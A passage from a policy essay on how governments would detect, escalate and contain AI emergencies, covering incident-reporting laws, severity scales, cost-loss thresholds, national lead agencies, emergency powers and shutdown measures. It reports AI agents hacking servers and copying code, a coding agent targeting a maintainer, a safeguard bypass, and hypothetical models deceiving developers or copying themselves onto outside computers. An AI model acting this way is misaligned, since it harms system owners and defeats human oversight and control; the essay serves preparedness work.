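| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 24 hours, on the same condition as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
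| EU Code of Practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; 10 days for a death | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The Act's duty has applied since August 2025; signing the Code is voluntary |

These deadlines run only from when the developer discovers the incident. If that takes a week, California might not hear of the incident until 22 days after it began, and New York until 10 days after. The 24-hour rules are faster, but they depend on the developer recognising that lives are at risk, which may be impossible if the harm is happening in a hospital the developer doesn't run. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and the law is better suited to that than to alerting a government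 to an emergency.

The state said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. According to the article, the law did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. Breaking into servers and copying code does not usually injure anyone and is unlikely to cause $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no confirmed harm is for models that deceive their own developer. The EU Code's five-day category looks like a better fit because it covers serious breaches in which nobody is hurt. However, the AI Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model.

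In August, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one expert said the request might also help the company by hindering its competitors. That is a reason to examine the proposal's details closely, but it addresses a real gap, since the July break-in happened during testing. In November, a state report recommended expanding incident reporting, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), but the recommendation is not yet law.

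### Sorting incidents by severity

The Future Society points out that reporting is not the same as response. After a report arrives, officials have to decide how serious the incident is, and for this they use escalation thresholds, criteria that move an incident to a higher level of response. For cyber incidents, the US government has a six-level scale, the Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which forms part of its national plan for responding to them. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, summarises the levels:

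| Level | Colour | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on national security, public safety, the economy or similar interests |
| 4 | Red | Severe, with significant consequences expected |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives |

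Federal policy treats anything at orange or above as a "significant" incident that needs special coordination. The middle levels depend on the harm an incident could cause, so officials can raise the level before anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face breach fell short of SB 53's threshold but would arguably have been yellow on this scale.

The lowest level, White, is less well suited to AI because it covers both incidents that don't matter and incidents that nobody has confirmed. An unconfirmed report that an AI system has copied itself onto outside computers would start there, alongside trivial glitches. Recording severity and confidence separately could fix this, as officials could then label the report "possibly black, probably false" and assign someone to check it at once. The scale is also meant for cyber incidents, so the officials who use it might never hear about a hospital model that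 gives bad advice.

### Testing thresholds on real incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested how well escalation criteria catch past AI incidents. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and reporting rules in other fields, such as public health and finance, and arranged them in a flowchart. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether existing rules exclude the incident, as they may for military systems. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control trigger immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.

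For other incidents, the assessor looks for earlier ones with the same root cause, so that a cluster of small incidents can count as one large one. The remaining criteria are the type of harm, its severity on a five-level scale, whether it is spreading across borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that other systems share. The possible outcomes are "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer support), and "discard".

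The team applied the flowchart to ten incidents, asking what evidence would have been available at different times. They then varied the details to see what would change the outcome.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, linked to China, that used Claude Code | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Sexualised deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Many smaller harms added together |
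| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Many smaller harms added together |
| GRU-funded fake news campaigns | Escalate | Shared pattern, cross-border spread, irreversible harm |
| Websites that fed Kremlin-aligned disinformation into AI training data | Escalate | Shared pattern, cross-border spread, irreversible harm |
| Moltbook's exposed database | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | Warning sign short of severe harm |
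| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Reported Israeli use of AI to identify military targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, but they were harder to apply to harm that builds up gradually. Grok's users made about 6,700 deepfakes an hour at the peak. A single image might score two or three for severity, and only the combined harm reached four or five. Even then, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level four in any single category of the written scale, so the decision to escalate depended on how the assessors added up the harms.

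Existing laws would probably miss more than this framework did. Most of their triggers require confirmed harm, whereas the World Health Organization's rules oblige countries to report a single case of smallpox. SB 53 also treats each incident separately, while EU rules for financial firms group technology failures that share a cause. Some legal thresholds are hard for a developer to apply. A bank can tell when a failure has affected 100,000 clients, but an AI company has no comparable way to tell whether its model has infringed a fundamental right.

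Some harms have no starting point. OpenAI disclosed that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Calling that level an emergency would make the emergency permanent, but officials may never look at it otherwise. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. This would require developers to agree on what to count and measure it continuously.

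Ten incidents can expose blind spots but are too few to show how common they are, and other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The test provides a good deal of evidence about missed emergencies but little about how often the criteria would raise a false alarm, because the sample contains no routine, harmless malfunctions.

### When is it worth declaring an emergency?

In the dosing example, three hospitals have now reported odd doses, and the health ministry has to decide whether to declare an emergency and suspend the model nationwide. All the figures here are invented. Declaring costs C = £20 million in overtime and postponed treatment. If the fault really is national, acting now rather than waiting until it is obvious saves L = £200 million worth of harm. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real. On average, declaring saves p × L and costs C, so the ministry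 should declare when

p > C/L = 20/200 = 10%.

Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss model. At the threshold for declaring an emergency, nine out of ten declarations would be false alarms, but declaring would still be worthwhile. The loss, L, includes only the harm that early action would prevent. If suspending the AI model would prevent little harm, L is small and the threshold is high, however severe the emergency is.

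A cheaper step is justified at a lower probability of an emergency. If asking every hospital to check doses by hand costs £1 million and would save £50 million in a real emergency, the ministry should do it whenever the probability of an emergency is above 2%. This is a good reason to have several levels of alert, so that officials can start with modest steps on weak evidence.

The calculation changes if a false alarm makes people less likely to heed the next one. Call that extra cost F. The ministry pays it only when the alarm is false, which has a probability of 1 − p, so it should declare when p × L > C + (1 − p) × F. Rearranged, this gives

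p > (C + F)/(L + F).

Suppose there is a 50% chance of another real emergency of the same size while people still remember the false alarm, and that the false alarm would make the response to it 20% less effective. F is then 50% × 20% × £200 million, or £20 million.

| Loss of effectiveness next time | F | Threshold for declaring |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 10% |
| 5% | £5 million | 12% |
| 20% | £20 million | 18% |
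| 50% | £50 million | 28% |

Missing a real emergency can damage trust too. If that would also cost £20 million, the 18% threshold falls to about 17%.

### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

The best evidence on the effects of false alarms comes from weather warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) studied US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of an area's warnings that were false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Other differences between the areas could explain some of this, but the study measured casualties instead of asking people what they would do.

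Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) reported a more reassuring result in *Crying Wolf*. They surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 threatened the state and then struck North Carolina. They found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on residents' decisions about whether to evacuate.

In a laboratory study, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had participants use a computer's advice to decide whether to salt roads against ice. Participants trusted the advice less and followed it less often when it included more false alarms, but a slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they were also told the probability of freezing.

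These results suggest that the effect exists but is usually modest, closer to the middle rows of the table than to the last. They apply only loosely to AI, because tornado warnings are routine in parts of the United States, while a warning of a national AI emergency would be rare and unfamiliar, perhaps more like the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. Hospital managers who have suspended a useful system because of a false alarm may also be more reluctant to act on the next warning than a family that has spent 20 minutes in a basement.

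### The cost of waiting to find the cause

Gomez and colleagues' flowchart, which considers attribution first, discarded the Indian ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology. That is defensible for one foiled plot, but in the first hours of an emergency, "unconfirmed" may only mean that nobody has checked yet. The framework leaves out whether anyone intended the harm, partly because assessors can rarely tell at that stage. They often can't tell what role AI played either.

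Even the developer may be slow to find out. Stimson (2026) reports in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* that OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agent was responsible for the Hugging Face hack. A health ministry without access to the developer's records would probably take longer.

Waiting does have a benefit, because it can prevent a false alarm. Suppose the ministry could find out for certain in six hours whether the dosing model is at fault. Let D be the savings it would lose by waiting. Using the same C and F as before, it should declare now when

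p > (C + F)/(C + F + D).

If the delay would forfeit £120 million of the £200 million, the threshold is 40/160, or 25%. If it would forfeit only £40 million, the threshold rises to 50%, and the ministry should usually wait. Whether to wait therefore depends on how quickly the harm is growing, which officials can often estimate before they know the cause, for instance by counting the hospitals that report odd doses each hour. If the investigation is likely to take a week, waiting gains little because most of the harm will have happened by then.

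Many early measures also work regardless of the cause. Checking doses by hand, for example, protects patients from a bad update, an attacker or a typing error in a hospital database. But the ministry needs to be more certain of the cause before it switches the model back on.

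## Who takes charge?

In May 2017 a computer worm called WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The health department had a plan for a large cyberattack that assigned roles to national and local bodies, but nobody had tested it locally. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, later found that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. Some hospitals called the police. Staff who had lost their email used WhatsApp and their own phones instead.

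Most governments have never faced an AI emergency, so they would start with plans written for other emergencies, such as cyberattacks or floods. The table below shows who would probably lead in four places and how much practice each has had.

| | Who would lead | Main plans | What they have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA for cyberattacks; no settled lead for other AI emergencies | Cyber plan of 2016, with a draft update | Real cyberattacks; AI tabletop exercises with companies in 2024 |
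| United Kingdom | The department responsible for the affected field, with the Cabinet Office leading on the broadest emergencies | General emergency plans | Storms, terrorist attacks, outbreaks and a pandemic exercise |
| China | The State Council for the gravest emergencies | National plan that lists AI; guidelines for AI services | The general system, in disasters and epidemics |
| European Union | The Commission's AI Office for models; national governments for emergency services | AI Act and Code of Practice; separate cyber crisis plans | Cyber crisis exercises |

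### The United States

The United States' closest equivalent to a national plan for AI emergencies is its National Cyber Incident Response Plan, published in 2016. CISA released a draft update in December 2024. Under the draft, according to Matthews, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group would coordinate the federal response. The FBI would pursue the attackers, CISA would give victims technical help, and intelligence officials would analyse the threat. Public consultation closed in February 2025, but Matthews still described the update as a draft in November 2026.

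The government used this arrangement in December 2020, when it formed a coordination group after hackers broke into federal agencies through software from SolarWinds. But the group coordinates agencies without commanding them, and each agency keeps control of its own staff.

The plan suits some AI emergencies much better than others. If criminals use AI to attack the power grid, the FBI and CISA have familiar jobs to do. If a faulty model recommends wrong doses in hospitals across the country, there is no attacker to pursue, and the federal health department would probably lead. It is less clear who would lead if an AI system copied itself onto rented computers. The FBI could investigate a break-in and CISA could advise the cloud provider, but neither agency's job includes deciding whether the developer must stop running the model.

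The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including its AI testing centre, CAISI, to work with industry on adding AI to the standards and methods that incident response teams use. It also called for changes to CISA's response playbooks, so that agencies' security chiefs would consult their AI officers. Those playbooks mainly cover federal agencies' computer systems. They would help a department whose chatbot had been leaking data, but they don't settle who would lead the response to a national emergency.

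The Future Society finds that the federal government has no plan for what to do when an AI system turns out to have a dangerous ability. This finding concerns the period before an attack, when a developer has discovered something alarming and officials have to decide what to do. The government may still have plans for responding to an AI-assisted cyberattack. In an account of the federal framework, Matthews mentions no newer plan for the period before an attack. The Future Society also finds that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

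CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with AI companies in 2024 and used them to write a playbook, published in January 2025, for sharing information about such incidents. Companies share information under the playbook voluntarily. The exercises gave officials and companies a chance to meet, but officials can learn little from rehearsing voluntary cooperation about what would happen if a company refused.

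### The United Kingdom

In Britain, the department responsible for a subject in normal times usually leads when something goes wrong. Under the UK Government's Resilience Action Plan, published in July 2025, each risk in the classified national assessment has a lead department that plans for it. The Cabinet Office says this puts people with the relevant expertise, contacts and powers in charge.

UK ministers and officials meet in COBR, a committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, during serious emergencies. Since 2025, a COBR Directorate has combined the unit that managed immediate crises with the team that worked on long-term resilience. An internal plan for each catastrophic risk divides the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department, according to the UK Government's June 2025 update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry.

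This system works best when officials can tell early what kind of emergency they have. The health department would presumably lead on the faulty dosing model. If banks relied on the same model, the Treasury and the financial authorities could also claim the lead. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, which regulates financial firms, say in a joint statement that they will monitor frontier AI and work with firms through an existing channel, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. With both patients and payments at risk, the health department and the Treasury could each rightly think it was leading. If a model escaped but had not yet harmed anybody, neither department might be responsible for it.

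The science and technology department would once have been the obvious choice to lead in that last case, but it no longer exists. On 20 July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke it up and appointed Kanishka Narayan as the first AI minister in the Cabinet, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). Four days later he appointed Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, to chair an AI Taskforce that reports directly to Burnham and has taken over the government's AI safety institute. This puts the technical experts closer to the prime minister, which should help in a crisis. But any emergency plan that names the old department now needs rewriting, and Narayan, Vallance, the Cabinet Office and the department for the affected field could all plausibly expect to be in charge.

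Responsibility was already unclear before the reorganisation. The Cabinet Office, supported by the Government Office for Science, led the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, which checks the country's response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment the UK's only active route for preparing for a sudden AI crisis, but they found no named body responsible for working out which AI capabilities departments collectively need. They recommend naming a lead institution, and if possible a lead office, for each type of AI crisis in advance. This would take few resources, and the decision would be much easier before departments were competing over a real emergency.

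The way the UK classifies AI makes the gap easier to overlook. In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control. The minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government kept all risks under review and that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk. Defence Online (2026) reports that the new edition added seven risks, including interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats. Officials now have more acute risks to plan for, but planning for a cyber scenario would not necessarily establish who should deal with a model that had escaped by itself.

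In *UK Resilience Academy*, an answer from April, Jarvis (2026) described a new programme in which independent experts examine plans for the most significant risks in the national assessment. These experts might well ask who leads on AI, but they will have less reason to if AI has no acute scenario of its own.

The government often uses its general crisis machinery. In the year to July 2026, COBR supported responses to heatwaves, three severe storms, a terrorist attack in Golders Green, an outbreak of meningitis B in Kent and a hantavirus outbreak on a ship. During one storm, the Cabinet Office sent two emergency alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. The published list of responses is not exhaustive, but it includes no AI emergency. Officials have therefore practised bringing departments together quickly, but not in a case where the main expert is a foreign company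 whose product may be the cause.

Preparedness for AI was still under discussion in December 2026, when the Institute for Government, a think tank, addressed *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* to Burnham's government.

### China

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. The listing is modest evidence, since it doesn't show what anyone would do, but in April 2025 President Xi Jinping also called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

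The Emergency Response Law, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. The law makes the State Council, China's cabinet, responsible for directing the response to the most serious emergencies, under the premier, and allows it to set up a national command body when needed. Who has the final say is therefore clearer in China than in the other three, although the law doesn't specify which ministry would supply the expertise on AI.

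TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has applied the four phases to AI. Its emergency guidelines for generative AI services, issued in September 2025, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare in advance, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when something goes wrong, and review their response afterwards. TC260 also wrote a broader AI Safety Governance Framework with the national computer emergency team. The framework covers loss of control and AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, but it isn't binding.

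Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and security problems, and that preparedness for catastrophe remains underdeveloped. Their proposal would only partly fill this gap. They want regulators to make developers test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safety measures, which they compare to making buildings fire-resistant rather than adding fire escapes. The emergency guidelines deal more with responding to an emergency, but they apply to AI services, and it is less clear who would step in if a model caused harm during a company's internal tests.

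The authorities have used the four-phase system in natural disasters, serious accidents and public health emergencies. That experience would help with evacuations and medical supplies, but probably less with finding every copy of a model.

### The European Union

Nobody would lead the response to an AI emergency for the whole of the EU. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer if it refuses. These powers come from product regulation, in which officials normally gather evidence and hear the company's side before they act. That process may be too slow for an emergency that grows by the hour.

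National governments run hospitals, police and civil protection services, and the EU treaties leave national security to them. If an emergency affected several countries, their governments would coordinate through the Council of the EU, which has a standing crisis arrangement chaired by the country holding the rotating presidency. A separate network connects the national agencies that manage large cyber incidents.

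Each country's health ministry could tell its hospitals to stop using the dosing model, while the AI Office dealt with the developer of the underlying model. This split is sensible as long as the ministries and the AI Office exchange information quickly, because a ministry might see the first injuries without knowing which model had caused them, and the AI Office might know that a model had changed but not which hospitals used it.

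Developers who sign the Code of Practice set risk tiers for their models, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when a model might pass the highest tier. Zhang and colleagues point out that authorities could use these estimates to plan ahead.

### How 24 countries compare

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) compares how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. Researchers in Beijing wrote it, with advice from experts in China and abroad. For each of 22 indicators, they searched for public evidence and placed each country in one of five tiers. The tiers for incident response are as follows.

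| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A plan that covers AI, a response to a real AI incident, and a review or improvements afterwards, plus either coordination between agencies or a record of recovery |
| A | A plan that covers AI; an AI exercise or a response to a real incident; and at least one of coordination, review or recovery |
| B | A plan that covers AI, plus coordination, an exercise or a response to a real incident |
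| C | A plan, an exercise or a response to a real incident |
| D | None of these |

Exercises and responses count only if they took place since 2024. A government with a plan and a coordinating committee would be in tier B, and one AI exercise would move it up to tier A.

About 40% of the 24 countries (nine or ten) reached tier A or S for incident response, while about two-thirds did so for detecting and monitoring risks. Governments are therefore better prepared to notice an AI problem than to deal with it. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, reached the top two tiers for sharing warnings and running exercises across borders. To reach those tiers, a country had to have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario and have either an agreement to share information about AI risks or a record of issuing joint warnings or guidance.

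Only about a fifth of the countries, or around five, reached the top two tiers for control over deployed AI systems. This indicator requires arrangements for suspending or withdrawing an AI system, or for humans to take over, and evidence that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted one since 2024. These countries have shown publicly that they can do what the health ministry in the dosing example would have to do.

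These figures could be too low or too high. The researchers counted only public evidence, so the UK's internal plans for catastrophic risks would not count. They also excluded general cybersecurity rules that don't mention AI, even though a good general plan may be useful in an AI emergency. But the tiers record whether something exists, with little regard to how good it is. A country can reach even tier S without ever holding an exercise if it has handled and reviewed one real incident, even a small one. The researchers give no overall scores or rankings and warn against applying the results to countries outside the sample.

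I treat 40% as a rough estimate of the share of countries that have begun to practise. It probably overstates how many could manage a severe emergency.

### Across borders

Chatham House proposes that diplomats draft "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance for AI emergencies that cross borders. Governments could then adopt them when a crisis creates the political will, rather than negotiate a response from scratch.

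Chatham House's main example comes from environmental law. Years before governments agreed in 2016 to phase down HFCs, greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, the United States had led work on a full draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol. When the politics changed, negotiators had a text to work from. Chatham House draws three requirements from such cases. States should settle an agreement's scope and main obligations in advance. The agreement should come in separate parts, so that governments can use those that fit the crisis and amend them later. And it should rely, at least partly, on existing enforcement bodies.

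The example supports drafting early, but it doesn't show how quickly governments could act in an emergency. They had years to discuss HFCs and didn't need the amendment urgently. A treaty drafted in advance is more likely to help in the months after an AI emergency than in the first hours.

Chatham House's proposals for existing institutions are better suited to those hours, because an institution can activate its own procedures without waiting for a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could develop procedures for AI incidents that cross borders. Extending the board's arrangements looks easier, because financial authorities already know each other and have legal powers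 over banks at home, and both the United States and China are members. The UN office has a wider remit but no comparable network of national regulators. Its procedures could establish whom to contact, but governments would still have to act.

For technical help, Chatham House suggests rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries, like those the World Health Organization sends to disease outbreaks. It sees the international network of AI safety institutes as the most promising host for these teams, because the institutes already test models together and some have agreements with leading developers. The network now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the World Internet Conference. Measuring models is useful preparation for an emergency, but the institutes would need new mandates and money to be on call for one.

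An allied team would also leave out important countries. China, for example, was not a founding member of the network. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, and the chair of that month's conference there issued a statement calling for international crisis-management mechanisms. Two sets of emergency contacts would be better than none, but if they didn't talk to each other, a warning given to one might not reach the other.

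Governments have long used direct lines to talk to each other in emergencies. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Chatham House recommends similar back-channels for AI. In its view, large multilateral meetings are too slow for an emergency but can give governments a common vocabulary to use over these channels.

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but either side can decline to use it. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call between the two defence chiefs. Little is public about any equivalent for AI emergencies. A military line would be an awkward substitute, since the people who understood the problem would probably work for a company or a testing institute.

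Governments might also hesitate to warn each other. A US official who told Beijing that an American model had escaped would be admitting a serious failure to a rival, and perhaps revealing what the model could do. The EU's Code of Practice addresses a similar fear among companies by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Two governments could agree on the same principle for warnings. They could also agree in advance on the minimum a warning should contain, such as which addresses the model was attacking and how to block it, so neither side would have to decide under pressure how much to reveal.

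### The dispute over emergency powers

A lead official may know what to do but lack the power to order it. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the UK government lacks the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and that current safeguards rely heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. Whittaker summarises the Centre's report in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

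The UK has a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The need must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers chose not to use these powers even for Covid-19, relying instead on public health law and a new act.

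In principle, ministers could probably use the Act to order a British data centre to switch off some machines. But they would have to believe that an emergency had begun or was imminent, and the evidence may be weak while an escaped model is still easy to contain. They would also be writing the rules during the crisis, and a company abroad could ignore them. So the think tank may be right about what the government could do in practice, even though the statute is broad. The Cabinet Office has asked for views ahead of a review of the Act, which is a chance to settle the question.

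Chatham House wants governments to prepare powers that take effect automatically when specified conditions are met. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict how a system operates, and activate international channels. Courts and strict transparency rules would guard against misuse.

The main reason to agree powers in advance is to save time. In the previous section's invented dosing example, a six-hour delay cost £120 million, or £20 million an hour. If the ministry had the evidence but needed two days to find a legal basis for acting, it would lose most of the benefit of detecting the fault early. Powers agreed in advance may also be more moderate than those a frightened parliament passes overnight.

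The first argument against emergency powers is that they can last for decades. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than four decades later. AI adds another danger, because whoever controls the most capable systems may gain a great deal of power. Mengesha and colleagues include concentration of power among their four classes of AI crisis. A leader who could take over an AI company's systems by declaring an emergency might use that power to cause such a crisis.

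Secrecy makes abuse of emergency powers harder to detect. Journalists and judges can see a flood for themselves, but the evidence that a model is deceiving its developers might consist of confidential test results that few outsiders could interpret, and officials might classify them. An automatic trigger doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide whether its conditions have been met. A government could exaggerate the evidence to gain the powers, or ignore it to avoid embarrassment.

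Much of the disagreement disappears once the powers are considered separately. An unnecessary demand for the dosing model's customer list does little harm, so officials could issue it at once and justify it to a judge later. An order to suspend the model in every hospital could harm patients, so it might take effect immediately but expire after 48 hours unless a court or parliament renewed it. Taking control of a company's data centres is much harder to justify, because it is the hardest power to reverse and the most useful to a government with bad intentions.

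Mengesha and colleagues offer a stricter test. Under one of their decision rules, a government counts only capabilities that help while placing the burden on itself and having minimal side effects on others. A duty team would pass this test, but a forced shutdown probably would not. The rule is good for deciding which powers a government can use without prior approval. It would be too cautious for all emergency planning, since it could leave a government with nothing strong enough to stop a fast-moving emergency.

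Neither side has much direct evidence, because governments have rarely used emergency powers against an AI system. I think the argument about speed justifies fast access to information and short suspensions, but anything further should need approval from someone outside the government.

### The companies that hold the switches

Even a minister with broad powers would depend on companies to carry out an order. The developer knows how to restore an earlier version of its model, the cloud provider knows which machines are running it, and a hospital's software supplier knows where it is installed. Officials who don't understand the system could easily make a mistake, such as shutting down a data centre that also handles ambulance calls.

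The company would then be both the government's main adviser and an interested party. It would lose revenue by switching off a popular model, and admitting fault may lead to lawsuits. These incentives could bias its advice even if nobody lies, because its engineers might sincerely prefer the explanation that lets them keep the service running.

Voluntary promises offer limited protection, because companies can revise them. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's current safety policy, from February 2026, makes any slowdown depend on whether rivals take measures that others can verify. A company that hesitates to slow down alone may also hesitate to be the only one switching off its AI systems, at least while the evidence is uncertain.

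Governments can reduce this dependence by having their own experts. Chatham House wants AI safety institutes to have a formal role in crises, with staff close to political leaders. The UK moved in this direction when it placed its institute under a taskforce that reports to the prime minister. An institute that has tested a model can at least question the developer's account. But much of its access comes from agreements with developers, so in a crisis it would have to press hard on companies whose goodwill it needs afterwards.

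Governments can also stop some uses of AI themselves, because they are customers. A health ministry may have no authority over a developer in California, but it can tell public hospitals to stop using a product. Before buying, it could write conditions into the contract, including a customer list that officials can see in an emergency, a contact who answers at night, and a duty to restore an earlier version on request. The World Internet Conference similarly suggests that governments consider companies' safety commitments in public procurement. Contract conditions would not cover private hospitals or open-weight models, but governments can set them without an emergency law.

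Mengesha and colleagues observe that a government can cut off computing power more easily if the computers are on its territory. The United States could send officials to many of the data centres that run leading models. Most other governments would have to ask an American company or the American government to act, so a good relationship with US officials may be more useful to them than a broad emergency law.

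Chatham House recommends emergency channels between governments and companies, including energy, mining and telecommunications firms as well as AI developers. Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments check their existing contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. They cite Chatham House's finding that people built these networks during, not before, the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and the Covid-19 pandemic. A simple first check would be to call each contact at night and ask whether the person who answers has the authority to shut systems down.

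## What can responders do once safeguards have failed?

Even if the person who answers the night-time call has the authority to shut systems down, shutting everything down at once could hurt the people who depend on those systems. Responders would therefore normally begin with the least disruptive measure and go further if the harm continued. They would restrict or withdraw the model, cut off its computers and networks, isolate the services it had affected, run essential services by hand, and finally restore clean versions. In practice these steps overlap. For example, a hospital has to be ready to check doses by hand before the ministry suspends the dosing model.

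### Restricting or withdrawing the model

A developer that runs its own model has several options short of switching it off. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes a list from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The developer can block suspicious users or admit only vetted ones, limit how often anyone can use the model, disable a dangerous feature, or bar the model from sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, with full withdrawal as the last resort. For example, the dosing model's developer might stop it from recommending doses but let it keep summarising patients' notes.

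Partial measures, such as blocking only some users, work only if the developer has built the means to apply them beforehand. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

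The episode shows that a company can withdraw a leading model and restore it within weeks. It was an easy case, though, because Anthropic ran the models itself and cooperated.

### Cutting off computers and networks

Withdrawing a model fails if someone has stolen it, or if it is running on machines its developer does not control. The cloud provider hosting those machines can then shut them down, and network operators can block their traffic. Both measures affect bystanders, since one data centre may serve thousands of businesses.

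Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expects the cost of containment to jump once a problem spreads beyond one data centre. A problem confined to a single site costs fairly little to contain, but one that has spread has probably reached far more than two or three sites. Responders might therefore go straight from closing one data centre to disrupting a whole region's networks. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient.

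### Isolating services and working by hand

Isolation means disconnecting the affected services so that the fault cannot spread to others. How hard this is depends on decisions made long before the failure. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, advise giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. If the dosing model can only make recommendations, a hospital can disconnect it with one change, but if it can also edit patients' records, order drugs and message pharmacies, staff have to find and close each connection.

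Once safeguards have failed, people have to do the system's work themselves. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the grid still had manual controls and staff who knew how to use them. A hospital that has relied on an AI system for years may lack both a manual fallback and staff who know how to use it.

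Staffing is often the tightest limit on what responders can do. Suppose a hypothetical hospital gives 1,200 doses a day that normally go through an AI model, and a pharmacist can check 160 in a shift. Five pharmacists can check 800, so 400 doses a day go unchecked or arrive late. But if only the riskiest third of doses need a pharmacist's check, three pharmacists are enough. The hospital can decide which drugs belong in that third much more safely before an emergency than during one.

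### Restoring clean versions

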